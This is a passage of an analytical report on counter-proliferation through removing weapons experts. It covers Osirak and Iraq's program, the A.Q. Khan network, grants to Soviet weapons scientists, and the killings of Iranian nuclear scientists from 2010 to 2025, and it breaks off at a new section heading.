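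Saddam wanted a bomb before Israel raided Osirak, Iraq's French reactor. He had publicly called the reactor a step toward an Arab atomic weapon in 1975, and between 1978 and 1981 he repeatedly told his aides that Iraq needed one. He might eventually have expanded the program even without the raid. The raid probably made him expand it sooner, and it moved the work to places where neither French technicians nor inspectors could see it.

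### The case for the raid

The best-known defense of the raid is by Jeremy Tamsett, whom Reiter discusses at length. Tamsett argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved too difficult, and that Iraq's failure to get a bomb by 1991 shows that the raid worked. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that enriching uranium was harder and took longer. The Duelfer Report, the American postwar account of Iraq's weapons programs, also found that losing Osirak pushed Iraq into secret enrichment, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005).

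Reiter replies that the inspectors and the French would have blocked the plutonium route anyway. He also points out that in 1991 Iraq had not yet solved several bomb design problems, which would have delayed a plutonium weapon too. These arguments are good for the 1980s but weaker for 1990, because the contract gave the French a role at the site only until 1989. When Saddam ordered a crash program after invading Kuwait, his scientists tried to make a bomb from the French reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring. With a working reactor, they might also have had some plutonium to divert, though not much by the lower estimates.

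*The Begin Doctrine*, from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, argues more broadly that later events postponed Iraq's program for much longer than the technical delay the raid caused. This is true, but those events were mainly an invasion that Saddam chose to launch and a war that he lost, neither of which Israel could have counted on in 1981.

### Why Iraq had no bomb by 1991

Poor management probably delayed Iraq's nuclear program more than the assassinations did. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes scientists who spent whole days in meetings blaming one another for delays. In 1985 they promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody was willing to tell him. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed an agency run by his son-in-law,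 Hussein Kamil, and Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of them.

Kamil ignored a rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for 1,000. Davis and Kay thought it was 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb, and Braut-Hegghammer thinks it would probably have had a weapon by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Coalition bombing in 1991 missed large parts of the program because the planners did not know about them. Inspectors found and dismantled the rest.

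### Why one program ended and the other grew

The supergun depended unusually heavily on Bull, who had the idea, designed the guns and dealt with the customer. Iraq's nuclear program had thousands of scientists. A history on exportcontrols.info suggests that only a few hundred of them were key, but that was still far more than anyone had tried to kill. The three men who died around 1980 were also working on a project whose pace France largely set.

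Saddam cared more about the bomb than the supergun. He kept funding the nuclear program through most of an eight-year war with Iran, despite years of poor results, and ordered a crash program when a new war was coming. The supergun would have given him much less, since he already had missiles that could hit cities. The bombing of Osirak also gave him a new reason to want a deterrent, whereas Bull's murder did not make a supergun any more useful.

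Both programs needed foreign parts, but the suppliers' governments treated the two differently. France and Italy wanted to sell nuclear equipment to Iraq around 1980, so Israel could not cut off the supply by frightening individual companies. West German companies later sold Iraq centrifuge technology. The supergun's tubes were enormous and came from a few steelmakers, and customs officers in several countries were willing to stop them in 1990. Iraq's nuclear suppliers faced comparable pressure only after the invasion of Kuwait.

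Iraq's nuclear program stopped even though it had kept nearly all its experts. In 1993 the CIA believed Iraq still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians, but by then inspectors had dismantled their equipment, and sanctions and further inspections prevented Iraq from rebuilding it.

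## Removal without killing: A.Q. Khan's network and the Soviet weapons scientists

Governments have also used nonlethal means to keep people from spreading weapons skills. The United States and its allies broke up a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan by using informants, seizing a cargo and making arrests. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, Europe, Japan and Russia paid tens of thousands of former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, so that they would have less reason to work for countries such as Iran or North Korea.

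### What Khan took from the Netherlands

Khan, a metallurgist with a Belgian doctorate, joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm, in May 1972. FDO was a subcontractor to the Dutch partner in Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium with centrifuges. According to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer 2005), Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, without clearance but with his employers' consent. In late 1974 he had 16 days of unsupervised access to two advanced German centrifuge designs, which he was translating into Dutch. India had tested a nuclear device that May, and by the time Khan had access to the designs, he had already written to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his help.

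Khan left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. Laufer considers the contacts more important than the technology. Bhutto gave Khan his own laboratory in July 1976, and it first enriched uranium in April 1978, less than 28 months after Khan's return. By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon. A rival organization, the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, developed the bombs.

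The Dutch could have arrested Khan. Their intelligence service had watched him since soon after he joined FDO, because he kept asking for technical information unrelated to his job. Ruud Lubbers, the economy minister in 1975, later said that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so it could follow him and learn more, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983, but he won his appeal because he had not received a proper summons.

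Arresting Khan in 1975 probably would not have ended Pakistan's enrichment program, since Pakistan had begun buying parts from Urenco's suppliers four months before he left. But it might have delayed the program by years. Iran bought centrifuge designs from Khan in 1987, struggled to build machines from them, and came back in 1993 for centrifuges and parts, according to openDemocracy. Pakistan had used similar designs with Khan in charge and was enriching uranium much sooner. Iran had other handicaps, including a war with Iraq that lasted until 1988, so Khan's presence can explain only part of the difference.

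### How the network sold centrifuges

In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. His laboratory was also moving to a faster centrifuge, the P-2, and no longer needed many of its older P-1 machines. He sold the surplus through many of the firms and middlemen who had supplied him.

Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, describe how Khan's network operated. Workshops in Malaysia, Turkey and South Africa made parts from imported metal and equipment, and many of the suppliers did not know what the parts were for. The workshops used false papers to ship the parts to Dubai, where the network repackaged them for the real customer. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, organized the production and handled the money.

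Iran received about 500 P-1 centrifuges in the mid-1990s, enough to make roughly a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium a year. North Korea got about two dozen centrifuges around 2000. Khan also appears to have offered Iraq a bomb design in 1990, but the Iraqis suspected a trap.

Libya ordered far more than the network's other customers. It wanted 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, with about a million parts in total. The network also supplied uranium gas for the machines, along with a bomb design that Pakistan had obtained from China. The finished plant could have produced enough uranium for about ten weapons a year. Albright and Hinderstein thought Libya could have assembled it in four or five years if nobody had exposed the network.

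### How the network ended

Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, forced Khan to retire from his laboratory in March 2001, partly because he suspected Khan of selling nuclear technology. The sales continued. That December Tahir signed a $13 million contract with a Malaysian factory for 25,000 centrifuge components, and Libya received the bomb design at about the same time. Khan was still free to do business, and much of the manufacturing now took place outside Pakistan.

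American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000. Its informants eventually included Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had supplied Khan since the 1970s, and his sons Urs and Marco. Urs allegedly oversaw production at the Malaysian factory. In June 2003 the family signed a $1 million contract with a CIA front company, according to Albright and Rietz in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*. According to press reports, Urs had been working for the CIA since 2000 or 2001, but his father's testimony suggested the family's cooperation began only in 2003.

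In October 2003 the German ship BBC China was carrying parts for about 1,000 centrifuges from Dubai to Libya. American and Italian officials had it stop at Taranto, in southern Italy, and removed five containers. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) explains that the cargo gave the United States and Britain proof they could show to others without exposing all their informants. The officials missed another container of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya in March 2004. The Libyans reported it themselves.

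Libya was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States about its weapons programs. After the seizure, Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had less room to bargain, and in December 2003 he publicly gave up the programs. Libya then told inspectors what it had bought abroad, which exposed much of the network.

Pakistan had been reluctant to arrest Khan because most Pakistanis regarded him as a national hero. In a New York hotel in 2003, CIA director George Tenet had confronted Musharraf with details of Khan's activities. At the end of January 2004 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, telephoned Musharraf and, by his own later account, warned him that the United States would make its evidence public within weeks. The journalist Gordon Corera, in a talk published by the Carnegie Council (2006), says the call signaled the end of Khan's career. On 4 February Khan confessed on Pakistani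 television and said he had acted without the government's knowledge. Musharraf soon pardoned him, but Khan spent several years under house arrest.

### The sentences

Courts outside Pakistan dealt with some of Khan's suppliers.

| Person | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| B.S.A. Tahir | Organizer and financier | Held for four years in Malaysia without charge |
| Urs Tinner | Made centrifuge parts | 50 months in prison, already served |
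| Marco Tinner | Handled the family firm's accounts | 41 months in prison, already served |
| Friedrich Tinner | Supplier since the 1970s | Two years, suspended |
| Gotthard Lerch | Equipment for Libya's plant | Five and a half years in Germany; served about two |
| Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges | Equipment for Libya's plant | Up to 18 years in South Africa, reduced in practice to five, mostly under house arrest |
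| Henk Slebos | Illegal exports to Pakistan | 18 months in the Netherlands, six of them suspended, and a fine |

The figure for Marco Tinner comes from The Express Tribune's *Switzerland sentences three AQ Khan network affiliates* (2012). Albright and Rietz, who attended the trial, give 2.4 years. Lerch's membership in the network is also disputed. The German prosecutor said Lerch had helped Libya but had not belonged to Khan's organization, according to DW's *Nuclear Advice* (2008).

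The network had more than 50 key people, and most of them never went to trial. The case against the Tinners nearly collapsed. Under American pressure, the Swiss government secretly ordered officials to destroy about 900,000 files of evidence, including records of the family's work for the CIA. Prosecutors rebuilt the case from surviving copies, then accepted a plea bargain. The judges thought the sentences too light and were not convinced that the Tinners had done much to bring down the network.

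### What the arrests stopped

Libya's program ended before Pakistan arrested Khan, so his removal cannot have been the cause. The seizure of the cargo and Gaddafi's wish for better relations with the West are more likely causes. Even with Khan's help, Libya might not have got a bomb. Much of its equipment had barely been unpacked, and some accounts attribute this to a lack of skilled people and capable institutions.

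The arrests probably prevented other sales. RUSI found no comparable network in the twenty years after the seizure. It is hard to tell how much Khan's own arrest contributed, because the network also lost its biggest customer, main factory and chief organizer within a few months. If he had died in 2001, Tahir and the suppliers might still have completed the Libyan order, since they already had the designs and the contracts.

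Pakistan kept its nuclear weapons, and Khan's earlier customers kept what they had bought. Iran later built better centrifuges of its own. In 2010 North Korea showed an American visitor a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. Both countries had also bought a lot of equipment without Khan's help. Albright and Hinderstein doubt that Iran could have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges without the network, while other researchers think a determined state can manage without such a supplier. Khan may well have saved Iran years of work without being indispensable.

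The arrests also could not recover every copy of the designs. Albright and Hinderstein thought the network's success depended on its library of drawings and manufacturing manuals, and warned that copies might become the core of another network. In 2012 some people still suspected that the Tinners had kept secret centrifuge and weapon designs. Anyone who obtained the files would still need people able to use them, and Libya had struggled to get such people even though the network offered technical help.

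### Paying Soviet weapons scientists

Khan already had a laboratory, money and fame when he sold his skills. After 1991, Western governments worried more about scientists who had lost their incomes. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, and some nuclear weapons scientists traveled to Moscow to protest, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge*.

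In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, which began work in 1994. Weapons scientists proposed civilian research projects, and the center paid for the ones it approved. The scientists could stay at their institutes, so the center did not need to find them new employers, which the West German government had tried to do for the rocket engineers in Egypt. In one project, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov studied how northern forests absorb and release carbon.

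By 2012 the center had spent more than $860 million on about 2,760 projects with some 74,000 participants, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013). About 10,000 participants specialized in biology. ISTC's *Fact Sheets* give totals of $1.2 billion and 76,000 scientists by the end of 2017, or less than $16,000 per scientist over more than two decades, including equipment and other project costs.

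The money may also have helped Russia keep its weapons institutes. Directors told the National Research Council that the grants had helped their institutes survive the 1990s. According to the Lincoln Daily News (2011), Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, argued that supporting weapons institutes probably undid whatever good the center had done. A defender of the program replied that Russia's military institutes were a smaller threat to the United States than the weapons programs of Iran and North Korea. That judgment was reasonable in 2011, but it depended on relations with Russia staying fairly good.

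### Whether the grants made scientists less willing to leave

The most direct evidence comes from Ball and Gerber's survey of more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty Russian institutes, reported in *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*. Half had received a Western grant, 12 percent had applied without success, and the rest had never applied. About a fifth of the scientists said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The share was 12 percent among those who had received grants and 25 percent among those who had not.

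Ball concluded that the programs worked. The difference is large, but the grants may not have caused all of it, because the center did not choose recipients at random. Scientists with good reputations and foreign contacts were probably more likely to win grants, and they also had better alternatives to working in North Korea. Comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one would have been a better test. Western grant recipients were also less willing to go than scientists who had only Russian grants, which suggests that something besides money mattered, perhaps contact with Western colleagues or the kind of person who got the grants.

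The survey also left out many of the people who mattered most. Russia's nuclear ministry refused access to its institutes, so Ball and Gerber had to study scientists elsewhere whose work could be relevant to weapons. Among those surveyed, people with experience of weapons research were as willing to leave as the others. The program being evaluated also paid for the survey, and scientists who said they would consider a job in Iran would not necessarily have taken one.

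Very few Soviet weapons scientists seem to have gone to work for foreign weapons programs. The National Academies' *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) reports that tens of thousands of Russian weapons specialists had left their laboratories but few had sold secrets. One possible exception spent three decades at a Soviet weapons institute and later worked in Iran. He denies having helped Iran's nuclear program, according to The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011).

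The grants probably deserve only part of the credit. Carrigan points out that the feared exodus did not happen even though the re-employment programs made slow progress. Countries seeking the bomb mostly train their own people, so there may have been few job offers for the grants to compete with. Some of that training took place in Russia, and the grants did nothing to stop Russian scientists from providing it. In 1998 the Russian government closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg on security grounds (Parrish and Robinson 2000), yet by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

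### How arrest and payment compare with killing

Grants are cheap per person but go to many people who would never have left. If they did cut the share of scientists willing to leave from 25 to 12 percent across all 76,000 recipients, about 10,000 fewer would have been willing to go, at a cost of roughly $120,000 each. Each departure actually prevented would have cost much more, because most willing scientists would never have received an offer. But unlike assassination, a grant program can work without identifying the scientists who are about to sell their skills, which even Ball and Gerber's survey could not have done.

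The main drawbacks of arresting Khan were political. The United States needed Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and did not want to push Musharraf too hard. Killing Khan would probably have put that help at much greater risk, given his standing in Pakistan. The pardon and house arrest let Musharraf end Khan's career without putting a national hero on trial.

Arrests and grants can also be reversed, which helps if the suspicion was wrong, but somebody has to keep them going. Khan later took back his confession and said he had only followed government orders. Russia left the ISTC in 2015, and the center moved its headquarters to Kazakhstan. In January 2026 the United States ordered its withdrawal from the ISTC's sister center in Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026). The scientists still have their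 skills, although many who were senior in 1991 have retired or died.

Suspects left alive can give investigators information. In South Africa, testimony from Johan Meyer, whose company had made equipment for Libya, led to further arrests. Tahir told the Malaysian police what Iran had paid for P-2 parts. But how much investigators learn depends on who holds the suspect. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question Khan in person, and the IAEA could only send him written questions.

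Gathering information also takes time, during which the suspect can carry on. The CIA let Khan go in 1975 to learn more about him. Pakistan then got its enrichment plant. According to Laufer, Western intelligence services apparently missed Khan's shift, about ten years later, from only buying centrifuge parts to also selling them.

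## Iran, 2007 to 2020: covert killings of nuclear scientists

Iran bought its first centrifuges from A.Q. Khan's network, and in 2007 it began enriching uranium in a large plant of its own. Between January 2010 and November 2020 assassins killed five Iranians connected with the nuclear program and wounded a sixth. Israel has neither confirmed nor denied responsibility, but most analysts blame the Mossad. Iran's output of enriched uranium rose throughout the worst years of the campaign. But that output is a poor measure of the campaign's effect on nuclear weapons research, where most of the victims had probably worked. Iran had halted its organized weapons research in 2003, before the killings began.

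### Enrichment and the Amad Plan

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and bombs normally use about 90 percent. The same centrifuges can produce both fuel and bomb material, so a country that makes reactor fuel is also closer to a bomb. Iran was secretly building its main enrichment plant at Natanz when an opposition group exposed it in 2002. In 2009 Iran admitted to a second plant at Fordow, under a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran's civilian atomic energy organization runs both plants, and IAEA inspectors count the centrifuges and measure the uranium.

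Weapons research was a separate and much smaller effort linked to the defense ministry. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), it began at a physics center in Tehran founded in 1989. By the early 2000s it had become the Amad Plan, run by the physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. His staff worked on detonators and explosives and studied how to fit a new warhead to a missile. In late 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq, senior officials ordered the work to stop because they were worried about security in the region. The staff stayed to write up their results, and then Iran cleaned or disposed of the workplaces. Fakhrizadeh led the organizations that followed, including SPND, a defense research organization he had founded by early 2011, which employed many of his former staff.

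Iran denied that it had ever had a coordinated weapons program. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort until the end of 2003, but that the effort had not advanced beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some of the relevant skills. Scattered work followed, including computer modeling of a bomb between 2005 and 2009. The agency had no credible indications of weapons work after 2009.

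### The victims and the different counts

| Date | Person | Role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2007 | Ardeshir Hosseinpour | Physicist, reportedly at a uranium conversion plant | Died, cause disputed |
| January 2010 | Masoud Alimohammadi | Particle physicist at the University of Tehran | Killed |
| November 2010 | Majid Shahriari | Nuclear engineer, expert on how neutrons move through materials | Killed |
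| November 2010 | Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani | Nuclear physicist | Wounded |
| July 2011 | Darioush Rezaeinejad | Electrical engineer at a security research facility | Killed |
| January 2012 | Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | Senior employee at Natanz | Killed |
| November 2020 | Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Head of the Amad Plan and later SPND | Killed |

The evidence of weapons work is much stronger for Fakhrizadeh than for the others. The UN Security Council sanctioned Abbasi-Davani in 2007 as a defense ministry scientist who worked closely with Fakhrizadeh. RFE/RL's *The Black List* (2020) reports that Alimohammadi's wife said he had secretly worked for the nuclear program. Early news reports wrongly described Rezaeinejad, a postgraduate student in electrical engineering, as a physics professor. Tobey notes that the head of Iran's nuclear program later confirmed Rezaeinejad's connection to it. Ahmadi Roshan,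 by contrast, worked in enrichment.

Nobody has established how Hosseinpour died. Tobey mentions reports of gas poisoning and a possible industrial accident. Others blamed the Mossad, and some reported radiation poisoning. His sister later accused Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from the regular army, of killing him because he had refused to help build a weapon.

Published counts range from four to about ten, partly because of this uncertainty. Iran Times (2020) counts four killings and leaves out Rezaeinejad. RFE/RL also leaves him out but includes Hosseinpour, so its total of five matches the number of confirmed killings but covers a different set of people. Other counts add men from the missile program. Responsible Statecraft's *Iran's nuclear advances went on, even as its scientists were picked off* (2020) includes Ali Mahmoudi Mimand, a colonel who died in his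 office in 2001, and Hassan Tehrani Moghaddam, a general who died in an explosion at a missile base in 2011. The total reaches ten if it includes the five confirmed killings, Hosseinpour, these two officers, Ahmadi Roshan's driver, and Abbasi-Davani, who was wounded.

### Uranium output during the killings

If the killings had seriously disrupted enrichment, production should have fallen or at least stopped growing. By the end of October 2009 Iran had made a total of 1,763 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, weighed as the gas that goes through the centrifuges (IAEA (2009)). The total was 3,135 kilograms a year later (IAEA (2010)) and 4,922 kilograms by November 2011. World Nuclear News' *Iran continues with enrichment program* gives 7,611 kilograms for November 2012, and Responsible Statecraft gives almost 16,000 for May 2015. These totals imply the following average rates.

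| Period | Attacks on scientists | Output per month |
|---|---|---|
| November 2008 to October 2009 | None | 80 kg |
| October 2009 to October 2010 | Alimohammadi killed | 120 kg |
| October 2010 to November 2011 | Shahriari and Rezaeinejad killed, Abbasi-Davani wounded | 145 kg |
| November 2011 to November 2012 | Ahmadi Roshan killed | 220 kg |
| November 2012 to May 2015 | None | 280 kg |

Ahmadi Roshan was the only victim known to have worked at Natanz, yet output there rose by about half in the year he died. The number of centrifuges there stayed between about 8,000 and 9,000 from late 2009 to late 2011. By November 2013 Iran had installed 15,420 of its basic model, the IR-1, and about 1,000 of a more advanced type, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center.

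Responsible Statecraft concludes from similar figures that the killings made little if any difference. That is probably right for enrichment, although output might have grown faster without the killings. The website also argues that Hosseinpour's death did not slow the program, because Iran had hardly any centrifuges in 2006 and thousands by 2009. This is weaker evidence, since a new plant would normally grow quickly and it isn't certain that anybody killed him.

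### Stuxnet, sanctions and the 2015 deal

The number of centrifuges in use at Natanz fell once, from about 5,000 in the spring of 2009 to 3,936 in early November. Alimohammadi was still alive then, so his death cannot explain the drop. The likely cause was Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which damaged centrifuges by changing their speed. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) estimated in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 machines in late 2009 or early 2010. According to Iran Times, their institute later found that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the buildup of enriched uranium.

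All enrichment at Natanz also stopped briefly in November 2010. On 16 November no centrifuges were receiving uranium, but 28 groups of them were running again about a week later (Institute for Science and International Security, 2010). Shahriari died on 29 November, after the plant had restarted.

Natanz had other problems. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, calculated that Iran needed 5,860 centrifuges to match the output of about 4,820 a year earlier. They suggested that the machines were aging, that Iran had not mastered their manufacture, and that Stuxnet might have shortened their lives, but they did not list the killings as a possible cause. Sanctions had also left Iran short of a special steel needed to make more centrifuges.

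Politics had a much clearer effect on Iran's nuclear program than the killings did. Iran added 1,861 centrifuges at Natanz in the three months before Hassan Rouhani was elected president in 2013, but only four in the three months after he took office, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *UN Nuclear Watchdog* (2013). Under the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran shipped 97 percent of its low-enriched uranium to Russia and put more than 13,000 centrifuges into storage. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits the following year.

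The killings might have helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but sanctions are the more likely reason, because they hurt the whole economy and Iran could end them by making a deal. The website Warrior Maven, drawing on an article by Ronen Bergman, says Israel added assassination to a strategy of sanctions, diplomatic pressure, support for opposition groups and blocking deliveries of nuclear technology.

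### What the enrichment figures leave out

Killing an expert on neutrons or detonators could set back weapons research without affecting the enrichment plant at Natanz, since such experts do not install centrifuges. Inspectors regularly visited the declared enrichment plants but had no comparable access to defense laboratories. In 2011 the IAEA acknowledged that it knew less about Iran's weapons-related work after 2003 than about its earlier work.

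The last signs of weapons-related work in Iran date from 2009, and the first confirmed killing followed in January 2010, so the killings may have ended what was left of that work. But Iran had stopped its coordinated program six years earlier, and at least one of the remaining projects may have been nearly finished anyway. A government told the IAEA that in about 2006 Iran had begun a four-year study of a device for starting a bomb's chain reaction. Any work that continued might also have been better hidden.

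The killings could have lengthened the time Iran would need to build a bomb if its leaders ever ordered one, although there was no completion date to delay until they did. Such a delay would have mattered more as Iran's uranium stockpile grew and fuel became less of an obstacle. It is a better argument for the killings than any effect on enrichment, but nobody outside Iran could measure it.

### The case for the killings

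The American Foreign Policy Council argued in a 2020 article that bombing cannot destroy knowledge. Iran could count on its experts to rebuild after an airstrike, so Israel had a growing interest in removing them. Wellerstein opposed the tactic, but he also thought it could seriously disrupt a program. He thought a program's structure mattered more than its size, because even a big organization may depend on a few people who connect its parts. He did not know whether the Iranians who had been killed by January 2012 were such people.

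Fakhrizadeh came closest, because he had led this work under a series of organizational names for about two decades and knew the people and what they had done. The records his staff made in 2003 would have limited the loss, but in 2018 Israeli agents stole a large archive of nuclear documents from a Tehran warehouse. If Iran had no copies, it depended more on the memories of people like Fakhrizadeh. But when he died in 2020, 17 years after the Amad Plan closed, he had long been a manager, and a new weapons effort would have needed people who could do the engineering.

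The killings may also have frightened other scientists. Israeli officials told Bergman that some Iranians had asked to move to civilian projects, but these officials had an interest in presenting the campaign as a success. In The Diplomat's *Are Iran Assassinations Working?*, written after Ahmadi Roshan's death, the analyst Dina Esfandiary judged that sabotage and assassination together had delayed Iran's nuclear program, though perhaps by only a few months. She believed that Iran had decided to pursue nuclear weapons and that the campaign had not changed that decision.

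Iran could also keep recruiting. Responsible Statecraft describes two well-funded universities with military ties, one of which takes large numbers of students on Revolutionary Guard scholarships. These universities would help Iran fill junior posts, but a graduate could not immediately replace someone with Shahriari's experience.

### The case against them

Tobey thought killing scientists could at most delay a program. Even that would require the attacker to predict whose skills the program would need, which is harder than finding out who had been important in the past. Senior scientists might matter less than engineers or the technicians who run the machines. He saw one advantage over bombing. A government can deny an assassination, so it may be less likely to provoke a war.

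He weighed this against several drawbacks. A program under attack becomes more secretive, and the killings make a negotiated settlement harder and invite revenge. They also give the government a reason, or an excuse, to keep its scientists away from IAEA inspectors, who need to know what each of them does.

Abbasi-Davani's career shows how an attempted killing can backfire. Within months of the bombing that wounded him, he became head of Iran's atomic energy organization, and in June 2011 he announced plans to triple production of uranium enriched to 20 percent. That September he told the IAEA's members that published sanctions documents had listed the names and addresses of Iranian scientists, and he demanded that the agency clear its name. Iran might well have expanded enrichment under another director, but the attempt had left an angry survivor in charge of dealing with the inspectors.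 He died in an Israeli attack in June 2025.

Hecker and Milani objected on moral grounds to all threats against scientists, including those from Iran's own government. They also argued that the world needs these experts' cooperation to reduce nuclear dangers. The 2015 nuclear deal partly supports the second argument, since nuclear specialists on both sides worked out its technical terms. But those specialists were not necessarily the people who knew most about weapons, and the negotiations succeeded despite the earlier killings.

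### Guards, trials and revenge

Iran gave its leading scientists bodyguards, and the killings stopped for almost nine years after January 2012. The National Interest's *Israel Tried to 'Eliminate' Iran's Nuclear Program By Killing Scientists* reports that the remaining targets may have been too well guarded. Iran Times reports instead that the Obama administration pressed Israel to stop. American pressure probably mattered, because Washington wanted a deal and further killings could have wrecked it. Protection did not always work, since Fakhrizadeh was killed while traveling in a guarded convoy.

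Iranian courts also punished people for espionage. In May 2012 Iran hanged Majid Jamali Fashi for Alimohammadi's murder, and Western intelligence officials reportedly confirmed that his confession was genuine. Another suspect, Maziar Ebrahimi, told the BBC after his release that interrogators had tortured him into a false confession. In 2016 Iran executed one of its own nuclear scientists, Shahram Amiri, for spying. He had disappeared in 2009, turned up in the United States and gone home the next year.

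Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said in 2011 that his country would not retaliate. In February 2012, a month after Ahmadi Roshan's death, bombers targeted Israeli diplomats in India and Georgia. Israel blamed Iran, which denied involvement.

### The December 2020 law

On 1 December 2020, four days after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law to expand the nuclear program. The law required the atomic energy organization to produce at least 120 kilograms of 20 percent enriched uranium a year and to install more advanced centrifuges. It also required the government to end the additional inspections Iran had accepted under the 2015 deal unless the other parties eased sanctions within about two months.

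Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent in January 2021, which is most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade, and restricted inspectors in February. It began enriching to 60 percent in April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. In November 2020, Iran had about 2,440 kilograms of enriched uranium, none of it above 5 percent. By June 2025, it had more than 400 kilograms at 60 percent and had installed almost 22,000 centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025).

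Fakhrizadeh's death was one of several causes of this expansion. A draft of the law was already before parliament when he died, and conservative members had wanted a tougher response to American sanctions. Rouhani's government opposed the law because it hoped to revive the nuclear deal with the incoming Biden administration. The killing probably helped the bill's supporters pass it quickly and made it harder for the government to resist. But Iran might have taken many of the same steps later even without the killing, and the move to 60 percent enrichment followed a separate act of sabotage.

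The inspectors lost access to much of the information they had used to follow the program. IAEA (2023) lists the tasks they could no longer perform, including daily visits to Natanz and Fordow on request and checks on how many centrifuge rotors Iran was making. They could still count the centrifuges installed at declared plants but could not tell how many others Iran had built and stored elsewhere.

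## Iran, 2025 to 2026: killing scientists openly in war

Israel killed more Iranian nuclear scientists in twelve days of June 2025 than assassins had killed since 2007, and this time it acknowledged the killings. More scientists died in the war that Israel and the United States began on 28 February 2026. By then Iran had a stock of uranium close to weapons grade, so the people who could turn it into a bomb mattered more than they had in 2010. The attacks also wrecked Iran's enrichment plants, and inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites, so it is hard to tell how much of any delay the deaths caused.

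### The list and the different counts

An Israeli commander says in PBS Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) that Israeli planners began with about 100 scientists. They then chose the ones they considered most valuable, about a dozen people according to L'Orient Today's *'Unprecedented operation'*, which summarizes a joint investigation by Frontline and the Washington Post. Israel killed nine of them in the opening strikes on 13 June. Mohammad Reza Seddighi Saber, who headed an explosives group at the defense research organization SPND, was away when a strike hit his home that day and killed his 17-year-old son. A second strike killed Saber on 24 June, the last day of the war, when he had joined his family for a ceremony in his son's honor.

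Sources give four different totals for the scientists killed. The Israeli military published one, and Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, gave another in an interview reported in Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* (July 2025) gives the most detailed count. The Telegraph reported the highest, as retold in Ynetnews' *‘Dead men walking’*.

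| Source of the count | Number killed | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli military | 11 | Named senior scientists |
| Zarka, 23 June | At least 14 | Physicists and nuclear engineers |
| Institute for Science and International Security | 19 | The military's 11 and 8 others from Iranian media |
| The Telegraph, August 2025 | More than 30 | Researchers |

The military counted only people it had meant to kill, while the Institute also counted other scientists who died. The Institute's eight additional names include an artificial intelligence expert who may have died only because a building across from his home exploded, and a chemical engineer married to one of the eleven. The Institute found no link between any of the eight and Iran's weapons organizations, though it had little information about them. It may also have counted one man twice, because the eight include an Ali Bekai Karimi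 and the military's list has an Ali Bakouei Ketrimi. Zarka's figure cannot include Saber, who died the day after Zarka gave it. Eleven is the best figure for how many weapons scientists Israel set out to kill.

### What the eleven had worked on

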